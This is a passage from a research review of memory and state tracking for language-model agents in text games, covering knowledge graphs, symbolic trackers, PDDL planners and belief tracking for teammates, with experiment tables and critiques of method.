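| AriGraph | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| AriGraph, no exploration step | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| AriGraph, no episodic memory | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
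| Human players, average | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

AriGraph also finished a Treasure Hunt with 36 rooms and seven keys, and reached 0.65 in the hardest Cooking game. The exploration step accounts for only a small part of these large differences. The agent that retrieved similar past replies is the most similar to AriGraph with the graph removed. Even without the exploration step, AriGraph scored nearly twice as high as that agent in Cleaning and more than twice as high in the other two games.

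However, the graph agent also gets a `go to` command, and none of the ablations removes it. Some of the agent's advantage may therefore come from a program that finds routes rather than from better memory for facts. The agent could also travel further within the step limit if a whole trip counts as one step.

Removing episodic memory had opposite effects in different games. It lowered the Cooking score from 1.00 to 0.64, presumably because the agent could no longer reread the recipe, but raised the score from 0.79 to 0.92 in Cleaning, where items keep moving. Old replies describe where things used to be, so they can bring back facts that the program has already deleted from the graph. The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) also attributes the difference to the need to recall instructions in Cooking and correct stale locations in Cleaning. It adds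 that searching further out from the first matches could lower performance in G-Memory, a different graph memory.

Averaging the best three of five attempts hides how often an agent failed. An agent that finished three times and made no progress twice would still score 1.00. The rule was the same for every agent, so it probably doesn't explain AriGraph's lead, but the scores aren't success rates.

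Anokhin and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the graphs were either, because the same fact can take many correct forms. With Llama 3 70B instead of GPT-4, AriGraph's scores fell to 0.47, 0.67 and 0.50. The weaker model may have written worse triples or made poorer use of good ones. In a separate test with random moves, the graphs grew faster when a weaker model wrote them, perhaps because they filled up with duplicates.

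A small experiment in the dungeon game *NetHack* comes closer to isolating the value of a map. An existing agent, NetPlay, normally reads a description of everything it has discovered on the current level. When the researchers showed it only the current room or corridor, its average score fell from 675 to 342. An agent with AriGraph and the same restricted view scored 593, so its own record seems to have made up for much of the missing information. But each agent played only three times, scores varied widely, and the AriGraph agent may also have planned differently from NetPlay.

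### Recording where things are not

Later work suggests that a record of failed searches can matter more than a good first guess about where to look. *MemPlan* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) reuses AriGraph's TextWorld games but uses a conventional planning program to make the decisions. A small language model translates between the game's text and the planner's symbols. The planner has the rules of the game in advance and works from a graph of what the agent has seen and a list of guesses that proved false, such as that the key is in a certain room.

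When the agent needs something it hasn't found, the planner considers the places where it might be. It prefers those that seem relevant given the graph, and it skips any that the agent has already ruled out. Song and Hoehndorf ran seven game instances three times each:

| Version | Score | Steps | Repeated checks per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 1.00 | 31 | 0 |
| No preference among places | 1.00 | 38 | 1 |
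| No list of ruled-out guesses | 0.64 | 60 | 12 |

Using the graph to rank places saved seven steps. Without the list of ruled-out guesses, the agent kept returning to places it had already searched and often failed to finish. This agrees with the RLiD result in ALFWorld, where a list of visited places kept a small model from going back to the same few cabinets. All three versions still used the graph as a map, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent could do without it.

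One weakness of the list is that the planner never reconsiders a place it has ruled out, so one misread reply could keep it from finding the key for the rest of the game. When a reply is ambiguous, lowering the place's probability would be safer than ruling it out.

Song and Hoehndorf also report higher scores than AriGraph's, but I would put little weight on that comparison.

The small language model had trained on labeled examples from two of the three kinds of game. In addition, the paper's sample planning file, from step 5 of a Treasure Hunt, lists the contents of lockers that are all still locked. No player could have seen those contents, so the planner may have received facts from the game's stored state, at least in that run.

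A graph can also raise success rates less in short games when the model is stronger. On 134 ALFWorld tasks, GPT-5.1 with ordinary ReAct prompting and no graph succeeded 98.5% of the time, compared with 100% for MemPlan. MemPlan averaged 6.9 steps, compared with 10.9 for ReAct. In household tasks like these, a better record now mostly saves steps, and differences in success are more likely to appear in longer games.

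### Three ways to give a model a map of *Zork*

In April 2026 John Aiken published zork-bench, which compares models playing *Zork I* with no map, with a map they draw as they go, and with a complete map from the start. Aiken counted how many rooms each model discovered over 500 turns. The models discovered rooms at similar rates when they drew their own maps, but differed widely when given the complete map. One model, Kimi K2.5, did about equally well in all three conditions, and a GLM model did rather well with no map. Most of the models found fewer than half the rooms and only a couple of treasures.

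Aiken suspects that the complete map hurt some models because it takes up so much of the prompt. But a player with a complete map also has less need to explore and may head straight for a treasure, so a low room count doesn't necessarily mean the player is lost. The models' similar results with self-drawn maps may not be an overall improvement, since drawing a map could have slowed the best explorers as well as helped the worst.

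The evidence is also very limited. Aiken doesn't report the number of runs or any error bars, and asks readers to help pay for more runs. A single run with Claude Sonnet cost $50, so there were probably only a few runs per model, perhaps one. These results are enough to suggest an experiment but not to rank the three kinds of map.

Even a correct map leaves out much of what a player has to track. In Affine Layer's *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?*, models played *Zork I* once each with the manual and a full guide, plus an image of the map if they could read images. GPT-4o mini dropped its lantern just before going through the one-way trap door, leaving it in the dark. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the guide closely until it reached the chimney, which it couldn't climb because it was still carrying a leaflet from the start of the game. Both models were going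 the right way but had lost track of what they were carrying or why it mattered. The highest model score in the results table is o3-pro's 222 out of 350, while a person with the same materials scored all 350. The commentary says the newer GPT-5.4 Pro almost finished the game, but the table gives it only 15 points.

Some wandering has a cause that a map would not fix. In *Stuck in the Maze*, abahgat watched small models without a map walk in circles in the *Zork* maze, and found that a software setting that discourages repeated words made navigation worse. It made the agent less likely to type `go north` twice in a row, even when that was the right route.

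### The rotating room

The ten-room dungeon that Claude Opus 5 finished in August 2026 required a record of causes as well as places. In its central puzzle, the player has to work out that a crank rotates a room two rooms away. The rotating room has only two openings, so each turn can open some passages and close others. A diagram beside the crank shows in green which sides line up.

derekjames's *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* reported in June that models up to Claude Opus 4.8 could not do this. The harness already kept a map and an inventory, and it made the model write hypotheses and revise them after each observation. Some models thought the crank controlled the diagram or changed the exits of the room they were in. When the diagram showed green to the south, they almost always looked for a way south out of their own room, although the rotating room was the one that had opened to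 the south.

By July the harness also kept a causal graph, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first causes the second. In *Testing Fable 5 on Text Adventure Games*, derekjames reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked out what the crank did but never added the arrow, which matters because the player has to use the crank again later. In a single trial, Claude Fable 5 did add the arrow, recording that the crank's third position opened the north arch of the foyer and including the supporting observation.

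Claude Opus 5 first had to discard two wrong beliefs, according to derekjames, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*:

| Belief | What the agent did | What it saw | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The crank turns the foyer | Turned the crank until east was green, then went to the foyer | The foyer's arches had not changed | Dropped the belief |
| The crank opens the gold lock | Turned the crank until south was green, then went to the lock | The lock had not changed | Dropped the belief |
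| The crank turns the room north of the foyer | Returned to the foyer | The north passage was open | Added the link to the causal graph |

The first two beliefs were false but useful, because each predicted a change in a particular place and the agent went there to check. The third came partly by luck. The agent noticed the open passage on its way back from the lock, apparently after walking through the foyer once without seeing it, but it had written beforehand that the trip would let it recheck the north arch.

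The agent finished the dungeon in 76 turns, compared with 48 for a perfect game. It had the most trouble with a magnifying glass that the player must use to focus light on a panel. It formed three wrong hypotheses, wasted seven turns, and put down the lantern it needed as a light source.

The older models failed even with a map and a list of hypotheses. It is unclear what the harness contributed to the later win, because derekjames kept changing it, most recently the night before the win, and there is no result for Claude Opus 5 without it.

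Even a full set of runs might not separate the model's contribution from the harness's. Suppose an older model never finishes, with or without the harness, and Claude Opus 5 finishes 60% of its games with the harness and none without it. The whole gain then depends on having both. If Claude Opus 5 also finished 60% without the harness, the harness would have added nothing. One successful run with the harness is compatible with either case. Removing the map, the hypothesis list and the causal graph one at a time would show which the agent needs. The map was probably the least important of the three in the crank puzzle, because the agent knew where the rooms were but was wrong about what the crank did.

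## Is state tracked better by a program than by the model?

A model that keeps its own notes can drop a fact or leave an old entry uncorrected. AriGraph has a similar weakness because a model decides which of its triples to delete. Several groups have moved this bookkeeping into a symbolic tracker, a program that updates stored facts by rule. The model reads those facts and chooses a command. It has much less to remember, but it can act only on what the program was written to store.

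### Parse, update, render

In *From History to State*, by Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), the program parses the newest reply, updates its variables, and writes them into the prompt as a short block of text. In ALFWorld, the variables include the target object, its destination, whether the agent is holding it, and which places the agent has checked. In the small house from the first section, such a program could read "The door is locked" after `open cellar door` and set the door's variable to locked. Every later prompt would list the door as locked until another reply changed the variable.

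The prompt contains this block, the task, the newest reply and the step before it, so it stays about the same length throughout the game. In ALFWorld it averaged about 180 tokens per turn, compared with 1,300 for a ReAct agent with the full history. With Qwen3-8B, the agent completed 89.6% of tasks in unfamiliar houses. The tracker doesn't account for all of this result, because Xie and colleagues also trained the model on successful games and then through reinforcement learning. The prompt is also shorter partly because it leaves out instructions and examples that the training made unnecessary.

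The main argument for tracking state in code is consistency. The survey by Li and colleagues cites a study in which trained models predicted the next state of games like ALFWorld with about 99% accuracy per step. Even errors this rare add up over a long game, as they do in a record that the model keeps rewriting. A correct rule in code avoids them and needs no extra model calls.

### What the program is allowed to see

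A tracking program can read either the same replies as the player or the game engine's stored state, and the choice greatly affects what an experiment shows. After turn 4 in the small house, a program that reads only the replies would record that the key was on the table at turn 1 and is no longer there. A program connected to the engine would record that the key is in the vase, and the player would walk straight to it. That player would finish sooner, but mostly because it had received information missing from the replies.

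Kumar and colleagues show how to avoid this in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds described to their agent in text. The engine has coordinates for everything, but their program builds its own grid without using them. It labels the starting square (0,0) and the direction the agent first faces "up". If the game describes a red ball one step ahead, the program puts a ball at (0,1). If the agent tries to step forward and the description stays the same, the program treats the step as failed.

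That last rule could be wrong, since a successful step through an empty area might leave the description unchanged. The program would then record the wrong position for the agent until something corrected it. A program that reads the engine's coordinates never has this problem, so its results overstate how well tracking from text would work.

### How a search finds tracking programs

Writing a tracker by hand takes time, and the programmer has to guess which facts the agent will need. Chittepu and colleagues instead search for programs automatically. Each program has this form:

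$$s_t = \phi(s_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1})$$

- $s_t$ is the new state, which the agent reads in place of the history.
- $s_{t-1}$ is the state after the previous turn.
- $o_t$ is the newest observation, and $a_{t-1}$ is the command that led to it.
- $\phi$ is the program, written in Python.

The program can also read the task description, but not the engine's state. Each family of tasks, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, gets its own program. The search works like this:

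1. It starts with a simple program that just collects the history.
2. GPT-5.6 Luna writes a new program by changing an existing one or combining two.
3. An agent, also running on Luna, plays the training games while reading only the new program's state. Each ALFWorld family has 12 training games.
4. If the program fails the test described below, Luna compares these games with games played from the full history and explains what information was missing. It then revises the program, up to three times.
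5. The best version joins the pool. After ten rounds in ALFWorld, or five in ScienceWorld, the search returns the program with the highest score.

To pass, a program must reach at least 90% of the full-history agent's success rate and produce shorter prompts than the starting program. Its score is its success rate minus 0.0005 for each token in the average prompt, so cutting 100 tokens raises the score as much as gaining 5 percentage points of success. A program could lose one more training game than another program and still score higher if its average prompt were about 170 tokens shorter.

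Luna's first program passed in only two of the ten task families. The searches improved on their best program 26 times, and 16 of those improvements came only after a revision. Across all ten families, the search used nearly 6,000 games and 17.7 million tokens for writing and reviewing programs. The finished programs run without calling a model.

### Searching for a mug

The program for simple pick-and-place tasks shows what the search found useful. It looks for phrases such as "you arrive at" and "on the shelf 1, you see". Suppose the task is to put a mug on a desk, in a room that also has two shelves and a dresser. The state would develop roughly like this:

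| Game's reply | Location | Searched | Still to search | Mug's location | Held | Phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lists the furniture | Middle of the room | None | Shelf 1, shelf 2, dresser | Unknown | Nothing | Search |
| At shelf 1, a pen | Shelf 1 | Shelf 1 | Shelf 2, dresser | Unknown | Nothing | Search |
| At shelf 2, a mug | Shelf 2 | Shelf 1, shelf 2 | Empty | Shelf 2 | Nothing | Pickup |

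The desk is missing from the places to search because the program leaves out the destination. When the agent finds the mug, the program changes the phase and empties the list, since the agent no longer needs to search. This keeps the prompt short, but it would be a mistake in a task that required two mugs. For two-object tasks, the search over programs found no structured program that did better than keeping the last 40 steps as raw text.

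The other ALFWorld programs add facts that their tasks require, such as whether an object is clean or hot. The programs are long for such simple chores, with 278 lines of code for pick-and-place and 428 for heating.

### Similar success with shorter prompts

Chittepu and colleagues tested the programs on 254 new games, playing each game three times. The first six rows below are ALFWorld families and the last four are from ScienceWorld. The success rates are averages over the three runs. The token counts are the average prompt length per step in one run.

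| Task family | Games | Success, full history | Success, program | Tokens, full history | Tokens, program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick and place | 47 | 99.3% | 95.7% | 281 | 82 |
| Look at object in light | 19 | 98.2% | 100.0% | 296 | 247 |
| Clean and place | 46 | 69.6% | 73.2% | 519 | 245 |
| Heat and place | 27 | 77.8% | 85.2% | 555 | 172 |
| Cool and place | 34 | 74.5% | 72.5% | 561 | 167 |
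| Two objects | 29 | 92.0% | 88.5% | 430 | 402 |
| Lifespan | 12 | 86.1% | 91.7% | 260 | 136 |
| Forces | 12 | 63.9% | 69.4% | 394 | 412 |
| Classification | 16 | 43.8% | 45.8% | 395 | 169 |
| Genetics | 12 | 69.4% | 86.1% | 401 | 247 |

Overall, agents with the programs played about as well as agents with the full history while using much less text, winning 81.9% of games compared with 80.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.8 points worse with the programs to 5.3 points better, so there is no good evidence that the programs improved play.

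The rows with few games are weak evidence on their own. In the forces tasks, both agents had the same information, because the program keeps the last 40 steps and every game ends by step 40. The full-history agent's scores still varied widely across its three runs, at 42%, 92% and 58%.

The information the program kept clearly mattered, because a prompt of similar length containing only recent steps worked less well. The researchers tested this by giving the agent only its most recent steps, choosing the number so that the prompt was about as long as the program's state. That agent won 71.9% of games, 10 percentage points fewer than with the programs. In pick-and-place tasks, where only two steps fit, the gap was 25.5 points.

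The closest thing to a direct comparison between a program and a model tests the programs against an agent that has a language model summarize its older history whenever the history gets too long. In one run of the 202 ALFWorld games, the success rates work out to 170 wins with the programs, 171 with the full history and 154 with the summaries. This favors the programs over the summaries, but the comparison was uneven because the search had tuned each program to its own task family, while the summarizer followed one fixed instruction.

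Another system in the comparison, ACON, does tune its summarizing instructions. It scored lower than the programs in four of the six ALFWorld task families. However, in four families its scores don't match any whole number of wins in the games the other agents played, so it may have played a different set. A cleaner experiment would have a program and a model fill in the same fields, and have the same agent play from each record.

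The token savings grow with the length of the game. In BabyAI, a grid world where Chittepu and colleagues allowed up to 576 steps, the full history reached 27,500 tokens while the program's state stayed at about 250. Success did not differ significantly, but 50 test games are too few to rule out a moderate loss.

The ALFWorld programs also worked with a model that was not used in the search. Qwen-3.5-397B scored 1.5 points lower with them than with the full history, which is well within the margin of error.

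### Hiding parts of the state

Chittepu and colleagues hid one group of fields at a time to find out which ones the agent needed. The program still updated its full state every turn, but the agent saw a copy without the hidden fields. They ran this test on the eight task families whose programs store structured facts.

| Hidden fields | Families that have them | Change in success |
| --- | --- | --- |
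| Progress, such as the phase of the task | 7 | −36.1 points |
| Recent observations | 4 | −29.3 points |
| Places searched or still to search | 5 | −29.1 points |
| Objects and containers | 8 | −15.5 points |
| Last action and its result | 5 | −10.0 points |
| Inventory | 7 | −8.5 points |
| Current location | 8 | −5.2 points |
| Target or goal | 8 | +0.5 points |

Hiding the entries that recorded which objects were already clean reduced success in the cleaning tasks from 73% to 4%. The agent found the right object, cleaned it, and kept cleaning it until it ran out of steps. In ALFWorld, the message that an object is clean appears only once, and the agent had no transcript, so the hidden entry would have been its only record.

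For the same reason, these losses show which facts an agent needs, but not how much the program adds to an ordinary agent, which could still find those facts in its history. The list of needed facts agrees with the RLiD and MemPlan results from earlier sections, where a record of places already searched made a large difference.

How often the agent mentions a state field is a poor guide to how much that field matters. In ALFWorld, only 2.4% of the agent's references to the state were to progress fields, but hiding those fields caused the largest drop in performance. The agent referred to the target far more often (22.8%), but hiding it had no effect because the prompt already stated the task.

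### Tools that the model has to call

Earlier systems also used code for part of the work, but not always for state tracking. Fang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Neurosymbolic Reasoners*, gave GPT-3.5 four symbolic modules: a calculator, a route finder, a sorter and a table of where household objects belong. Each module served one type of short text game. In the map game, the agent could type `next step to pantry`, and the route finder would return the next room and the rest of the route.

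The agent averaged 88% of the maximum score, but the researchers never ran it without the modules, so that figure doesn't show whether the modules helped. They did report results with and without the modules for two other agents. With the modules, a smaller model trained on expert games rose from 72% to 99%, while a reinforcement-learning agent fell from 20% to 14%. Modules seem to help only when the agent uses them at the right times.

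GPT-3.5 often lost track of the route it had just received and had to request it again. It took 15 steps per map game, compared with 10 for the model trained on expert games. The code had found the route correctly, but nothing repeated it to the model on later turns. A tracker that prints its state every turn avoids this problem.

### Letting a planner choose the moves

A program can also choose the moves, as the planner in MemPlan does. In *PDDLEGO* (Zhang, Jansen and colleagues, 2024), a language model uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) to describe what it has found, and a planner then works out the moves.

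A PDDL description has two files. The domain file defines the possible actions, with the conditions each one requires and the effects it has. The problem file lists the objects, the facts that are currently true, and the goal. A simple rule for walking between rooms could look like this:

```
(:action move
  :parameters (?a ?b - room ?d - direction)
  :precondition (and (at ?a) (connected ?a ?b ?d))
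  :effect (and (not (at ?a)) (at ?b)))
```

The names with question marks are blanks that the planner fills in. After turn 1 in the small house, the problem file might contain these lines:

```
(:init (at kitchen)
       (connected kitchen hall south)
       (connected kitchen room1 east))
(:goal (at room1))
```

Here `room1` stands for the unknown room to the east. The planner finds that moving east reaches the goal, and the agent moves east. The model then replaces `room1` with `study` and adds whatever the game describes there.

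The player's real goal may depend on something it hasn't found yet, such as a coin in an unknown room. The planner can't plan for that goal yet, so PDDLego gives it a smaller one, such as reaching an unvisited room. Exploring adds facts to the file until a plan for the real goal becomes possible.

Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of PDDLego with asking GPT-4 Turbo for each action directly. In one version, the model rewrites the whole problem file after each observation, and in the other it writes only the changes.

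| Game | Model picks actions | Planner, file rewritten | Planner, file edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin Collector, 11 rooms | 94% | 58% | 78% |
| Cooking, 2 rooms | 4% | 94% | 98% |
| Cooking, 5 rooms | 0% | 16% | 46% |

In every game, editing the file worked better than rewriting it, probably because rewriting gives the model a chance to drop or garble old facts. The seemingly decisive cooking results don't come from better tracking alone, because the researchers had written the cooking rules into the domain file by hand and a program automatically picked up every ingredient the agent found. The model that chose its own actions read the same rules in its prompt but had to do everything itself, without writing any reasoning first.

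In Coin Collector, the planner won fewer games. Zhang and colleagues report that it was 43% more efficient, averaging 7.8 steps instead of 13.6, but each average covers only the games that method won, and the planner may have won mostly easier games, which take fewer steps. It did issue fewer invalid commands, 0.2 per game compared with 3.3.

A follow-up, PDDLego+, has the model write both files and correct them when the planner or the game reports an error. In *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (Gong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), o3-mini succeeded 86% of the time in Coin Collector and 38% in ALFWorld with PDDLego+, compared with 52% and 5% when it chose actions directly. Success in Coin Collector was about as high with 11 rooms as with three. But GPT-4.1 won 94% of Coin Collector games by choosing its own actions and only 48% with PDDLego+, because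 it often failed to write a file that the planner could use.

### Turning written rules into a simulator

Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, start from a game's written rules instead of its replies. They invented a two-player game called FLUX, which starts with the row 2, 1, 3, 1, 2. On each turn, a player doubles one number or halves it, rounding down, and any number that reaches zero disappears. The Shrinker wins if only one number is left, and the Amplifier wins if the total goes above 20. If neither player has won by move 15, the Shrinker wins if fewer than three numbers remain, and otherwise the Amplifier wins.

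A language model turned these rules into a Python simulator. A second agent practiced in the simulator for 30,000 games, using Q-learning to build a table rating each move in each position. This agent played GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which read the rules and chose their moves turn by turn. It won 79% of the games and the language models won 11%. The remaining 10% ended in invalid moves, such as choosing a number that had already disappeared.

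Alaswad and colleagues see this as a sign that language models have trouble keeping a persistent state. That explanation is weak, because the prompt showed the current row of numbers on every turn, so the models had almost nothing to remember. The obvious difference is that the Q-learning agent had practiced on 30,000 games and the models on none. The researchers could have tested the value of the simulator by letting the models try out moves in it before choosing one.

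Having the exact state didn't make the trained agent a strong player either. As the Shrinker, it lost all 1,000 games against a simple hand-written rule that looks one move ahead. The researchers call the experiment a case study. It used old language models and one small game with no hidden information. It shows that a model can turn clear written rules into a working program, but most adventure games don't give the player such rules.

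### Where programs fail

The most common risk of tracking state with a program is that the game will use wording the program doesn't recognize. A program that looks for "you arrive at" works in ALFWorld because the game always uses that phrase. In *Zork*, where every room has its own description, the same program would miss the move and keep reporting the old location. The agent and the researcher might not notice, because the program wouldn't produce an error.

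Having a model read the text makes the system more flexible but brings back misreadings. In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, the player is in a kitchen with a closed "patio door" and a closed "plain door". The model recorded rooms called "patio" and "plain" behind them, but the patio door led to the backyard. The plan still worked because going through the door was the right move whatever lay behind it.

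In the same game, the player could walk straight from the backyard to the driveway, but the model's files had no way to describe an opening without a door. The model recorded a closed door instead, and the resulting plan included a step to open it. After the game returned an error message that there was no door, the model added a new kind of fact for open passages. This repair depended on a clear error message. The original game often gives only vague ones, so the researchers had written more helpful replacements.

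Gong and colleagues also examined 27 errors that o3-mini failed to fix in ALFWorld. About a third were PDDL syntax errors, and another third were wrong conditions or effects for an action. In the rest, the model set impossible goals, omitted rooms it had already observed, or included objects that didn't exist, such as a wine bottle in a cabinet, so the planner applied sound logic to false facts.

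*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes a compromise in which a model reads the observations but can change the state only through typed edits to a fixed list of fields. The model has to list any fields it couldn't determine, and it must not delete an entry just because a later observation omits it. These rules should prevent some of the forgetting that Gong and colleagues found, but the model still can't record a fact that fits none of the fields. In the dungeon with the rotating room, for example, a tracker with fields only for rooms, exits and objects couldn't store the fact that the crank turns the room.

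Each tracker also tends to work for only one kind of game. Xie and colleagues use a separate tracker for each task family, and Zhang and colleagues wrote a new domain file for each game. Automatic search removes much of the manual work, but it needs many similar games to practice on and a way to score them. ALFWorld can supply both, but *Zork I* is a single game, and an agent playing it for the first time can't run hundreds of trial games to learn what to record.

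None of the programs that Chittepu and colleagues found tracks what another player knows, because ALFWorld and ScienceWorld have no other players. In the small house, a tracker would need a field for the partner's knowledge to record that the partner probably knows where the key went. The game never states this, so a program would have to infer it from who was in which room and when.

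## Can agents keep track of what their partners know?

In a team game, a partner can learn or miss something while the player is elsewhere, and messages can change what everyone believes. *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* tests whether agents can keep track of this in a text game about defusing bombs. GPT-4 agents with a written belief state finished in fewer than half as many rounds as those without one and answered more questions about their partners correctly. That is surprising because the belief state did not record what the partners knew.

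### Three agents and five bombs

Three agents, Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, search five rooms for five bombs. Each bomb has a sequence of one to three colors, and the team must cut it with wire cutters of those colors in that order. Alpha carries red and green cutters, Bravo green and blue, and Charlie blue and red, so a red-green-blue bomb takes at least two agents. Each correct cut earns 10 points, for a maximum of 90.

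In each round, an agent can move to a neighboring room, inspect a bomb to learn its sequence, or use a cutter. It can also send a message to both teammates. The game shows each agent the contents of its own room, the score, and where its teammates are, but not what they did or found. If Bravo inspects a bomb in Room 6 and says nothing, Alpha knows that Bravo is in Room 6 but not what the sequence is.

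The prompt contains the rules and only the last two rounds of history. In one version of the experiment, each agent also keeps a belief text and updates it after every observation, before choosing an action. The researchers wrote the first belief text to show the format and left the model to work out how to update it. It covers:

- the agent's name, the round, the score and the contents of the current room
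- where each teammate is and which cutters each one carries
- which rooms connect
- where each bomb is and what its sequence is, if the agent knows
- the allowed actions and how to type them

For example, after inspecting bomb 1, Alpha changed its sequence from "unknown" to "red". It could still read this entry many rounds later.

| Team | Score | Rounds | Valid actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
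| Random actions | 38 | 30.0 | Not applicable |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 43 | 30.0 | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 28.3 | 71.8% |
| GPT-4 with belief text | 90 | 12.3 | 86.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 11.0 | Not applicable |
| Central planner | 90 | 6.0 | Not applicable |

Games end after 30 rounds, so GPT-4 only just finished in time without the belief text. With the belief text, it was nearly as fast as agents trained for 45 million steps. The planner was twice as fast, finishing in six rounds, but it had complete information and chose every agent's moves, so a team with private observations can't realistically be expected to match it.

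### Better tracking or a longer memory?

The researchers ran only three trials per condition, but the difference in rounds is probably not luck. Given the 30-round limit and the small spread between trials, every game with the belief text must have been shorter than every game without it. Still, three games cover few layouts, and the result comes from one model. The researchers announced tests of ChatGPT and GPT-4, each with and without the belief text, but their tables omit ChatGPT with it. That result would have been useful because small models in other experiments sometimes did worse with records they wrote themselves.

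The two-round memory is a bigger problem. Suppose Alpha inspects a bomb in round 3 and returns in round 7 to cut it. Without the belief text, the bomb's sequence is no longer in Alpha's prompt, so Alpha has to inspect again, ask a teammate or guess. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do the same. The comparison therefore shows that notes help an agent that can't see most of its own history, but not that GPT-4 would track the game badly if it could see that history.

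Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, propose that an aid should help most when it targets the part of the process that failed. In the belief-text experiment, that part could be memory or tracking, and the results don't show which. A 30-round game would easily fit in a current model's context window, so researchers could now test this by giving every agent the full history and only some of them the belief text.

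The belief text also repeated the map, the tools and the allowed commands just before each decision. These were already in the rules at the start of the prompt, but the researchers found that agents often overlooked details so far from the question. Some of the drop in invalid actions may therefore come from the reminder, which would work equally well without updates. The published starting belief text also omits a hallway between Rooms 3 and 8 that appears in the rules, so an agent that relied on it would take a detour through Room 0.

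### Why did answers about partners improve?

After an agent acted, the researchers asked it yes-or-no questions about the result. Some were about the agent's own knowledge, such as whether it knew a bomb's sequence. First-order questions were about whether a teammate knew the sequence, and second-order questions were about whether the teammate knew that the agent knew it.

| Questions | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with belief text |
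| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own knowledge | 79.0% | 80.0% | 97.2% |
| First-order | 41.9% | 60.0% | 80.1% |
| Second-order | 11.6% | 64.3% | 69.4% |

The belief text recorded where the teammates were, but not what they had seen or heard. It could still help with first-order questions, because an agent needs to know the facts before it can judge who else knows them. If Alpha has forgotten that anyone inspected bomb 3, it will probably also misjudge whether Charlie knows the bomb's sequence. Scores on the agents' own knowledge rose from 80% to 97%, which fits this explanation.

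The two GPT-4 teams also answered different questions, because the researchers quizzed each team about its own games. A 12-round game has fewer visits and messages to remember than a 28-round game. The team with the belief text attempted fewer impossible moves, so it probably sent fewer misleading messages about them. For both reasons, its quiz may have been easier. To rule this out, the researchers could have stopped a game, given both versions of the agent the same history, and asked them the same questions.

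Second-order answers improved by only 5 points, compared with 20 for first-order answers. To answer a second-order question, Alpha needs to remember what it told Charlie and what Charlie saw it do, but the format of the belief text didn't include either. The researchers suggest adding what teammates know to the text in future work.

The scores also depend on human judgment. Annotators read the full log and decided what each teammate should know, based on whether the teammate had seen the event, had been in the room before, or had received a message about it. These criteria can conflict, as when the question is whether Charlie knows the current contents of Room 5 after visiting it and leaving. The researchers count GPT-4's answer as correct if it is "no" with the explanation that Charlie knows only what was there earlier. Another annotator might have accepted "yes" if nothing in the room had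 changed. A 5-point difference in scores could easily depend on such decisions.

ChatGPT's 11.6% on second-order questions is also strange, since guessing at random should get about half right. ChatGPT may have nearly always said no when the correct answer was usually yes. If so, an agent that always said yes would have scored about 88%, well above GPT-4. The annotators may instead have marked down answers with bad explanations. Either way, the percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often the correct answer was yes.

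### A move that never happened

The hardest questions involved false messages. In one game, Alpha told the team it was moving to Room 8, but no hallway led there from its current room. Agents write their action and message in the same reply, so Alpha announced the move before learning that it was impossible.

The researchers then asked Alpha whether Charlie was aware that Alpha knew the contents of Room 8. To answer well, Alpha has to work through several steps:

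1. Alpha never reached Room 8, so it does not know what is there.
2. Charlie read the message and may therefore think that Alpha does know.
3. Charlie can also see Alpha's current location, and could work out from this that the move failed.
4. What Charlie believes depends on whether it noticed the conflict between the message and the location.

The question also assumes something false. Strictly, the answer is no, because Charlie can't be aware of knowledge that Alpha doesn't have, but a bare "no" would leave out the important possibility that Charlie has been misled. The annotators' own answer takes three sentences and ends by mistakenly referring to Room 5 instead of Room 8.

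When given the belief text, GPT-4 replied that Charlie was "not explicitly aware" of Alpha's knowledge but might assume that Alpha would eventually learn what was in the room. This reply accounted for the message but not for the fact that Alpha had never arrived.

A false announcement can also harm the team's play. Suppose Room 8 contains a bomb that Bravo could defuse, but Alpha has falsely announced that it is checking that room. If Bravo believes Alpha, Bravo searches elsewhere and nobody goes to Room 8. A belief text can make this worse because the announcement disappears from the prompt after two rounds, while a note saying "Alpha is checking Room 8" can remain until someone corrects it. The bomb game shows everyone's location, so Bravo could notice that Alpha is elsewhere. But in the small house from the first section, partners see each other only when they share a room, so nothing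 would contradict the note.

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how such errors spread more widely. One agent stores another's claim without checking it, then later passes it on as fact. Repetition can make the claim seem better supported, even if every repetition goes back to the same mistake. The paper recommends recording where claims came from and having agents check them against each other. For failed moves, the harness could more simply hold each message until the game has processed the action, then attach the result. Charlie would read that Alpha had tried to enter Room 8 and failed.

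This would not catch messages that are false for other reasons. In a log from *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*, an agent named Bob tells his partner that he will put a loaf of bread into an orange and carry the orange to a bed. The plan is impossible, but Bob has not tried it yet, so there is no failed action to report.

### One graph for each character

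*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) presents SymbolicToM, a program that reads a short story and records what its characters believe. It builds separate knowledge graphs for each character's beliefs, for what each character thinks another believes, and for the true state of the world.

In one of their stories, Alice puts celery in a basket and leaves the room. Bob then moves the celery to a box. The graphs record its location as follows:

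| Graph | Before Alice leaves | After Bob moves the celery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True state | Basket | Box |
| Bob's beliefs | Basket | Box |
| Alice's beliefs | Basket | Basket |
| What Bob thinks Alice believes | Basket | Basket |
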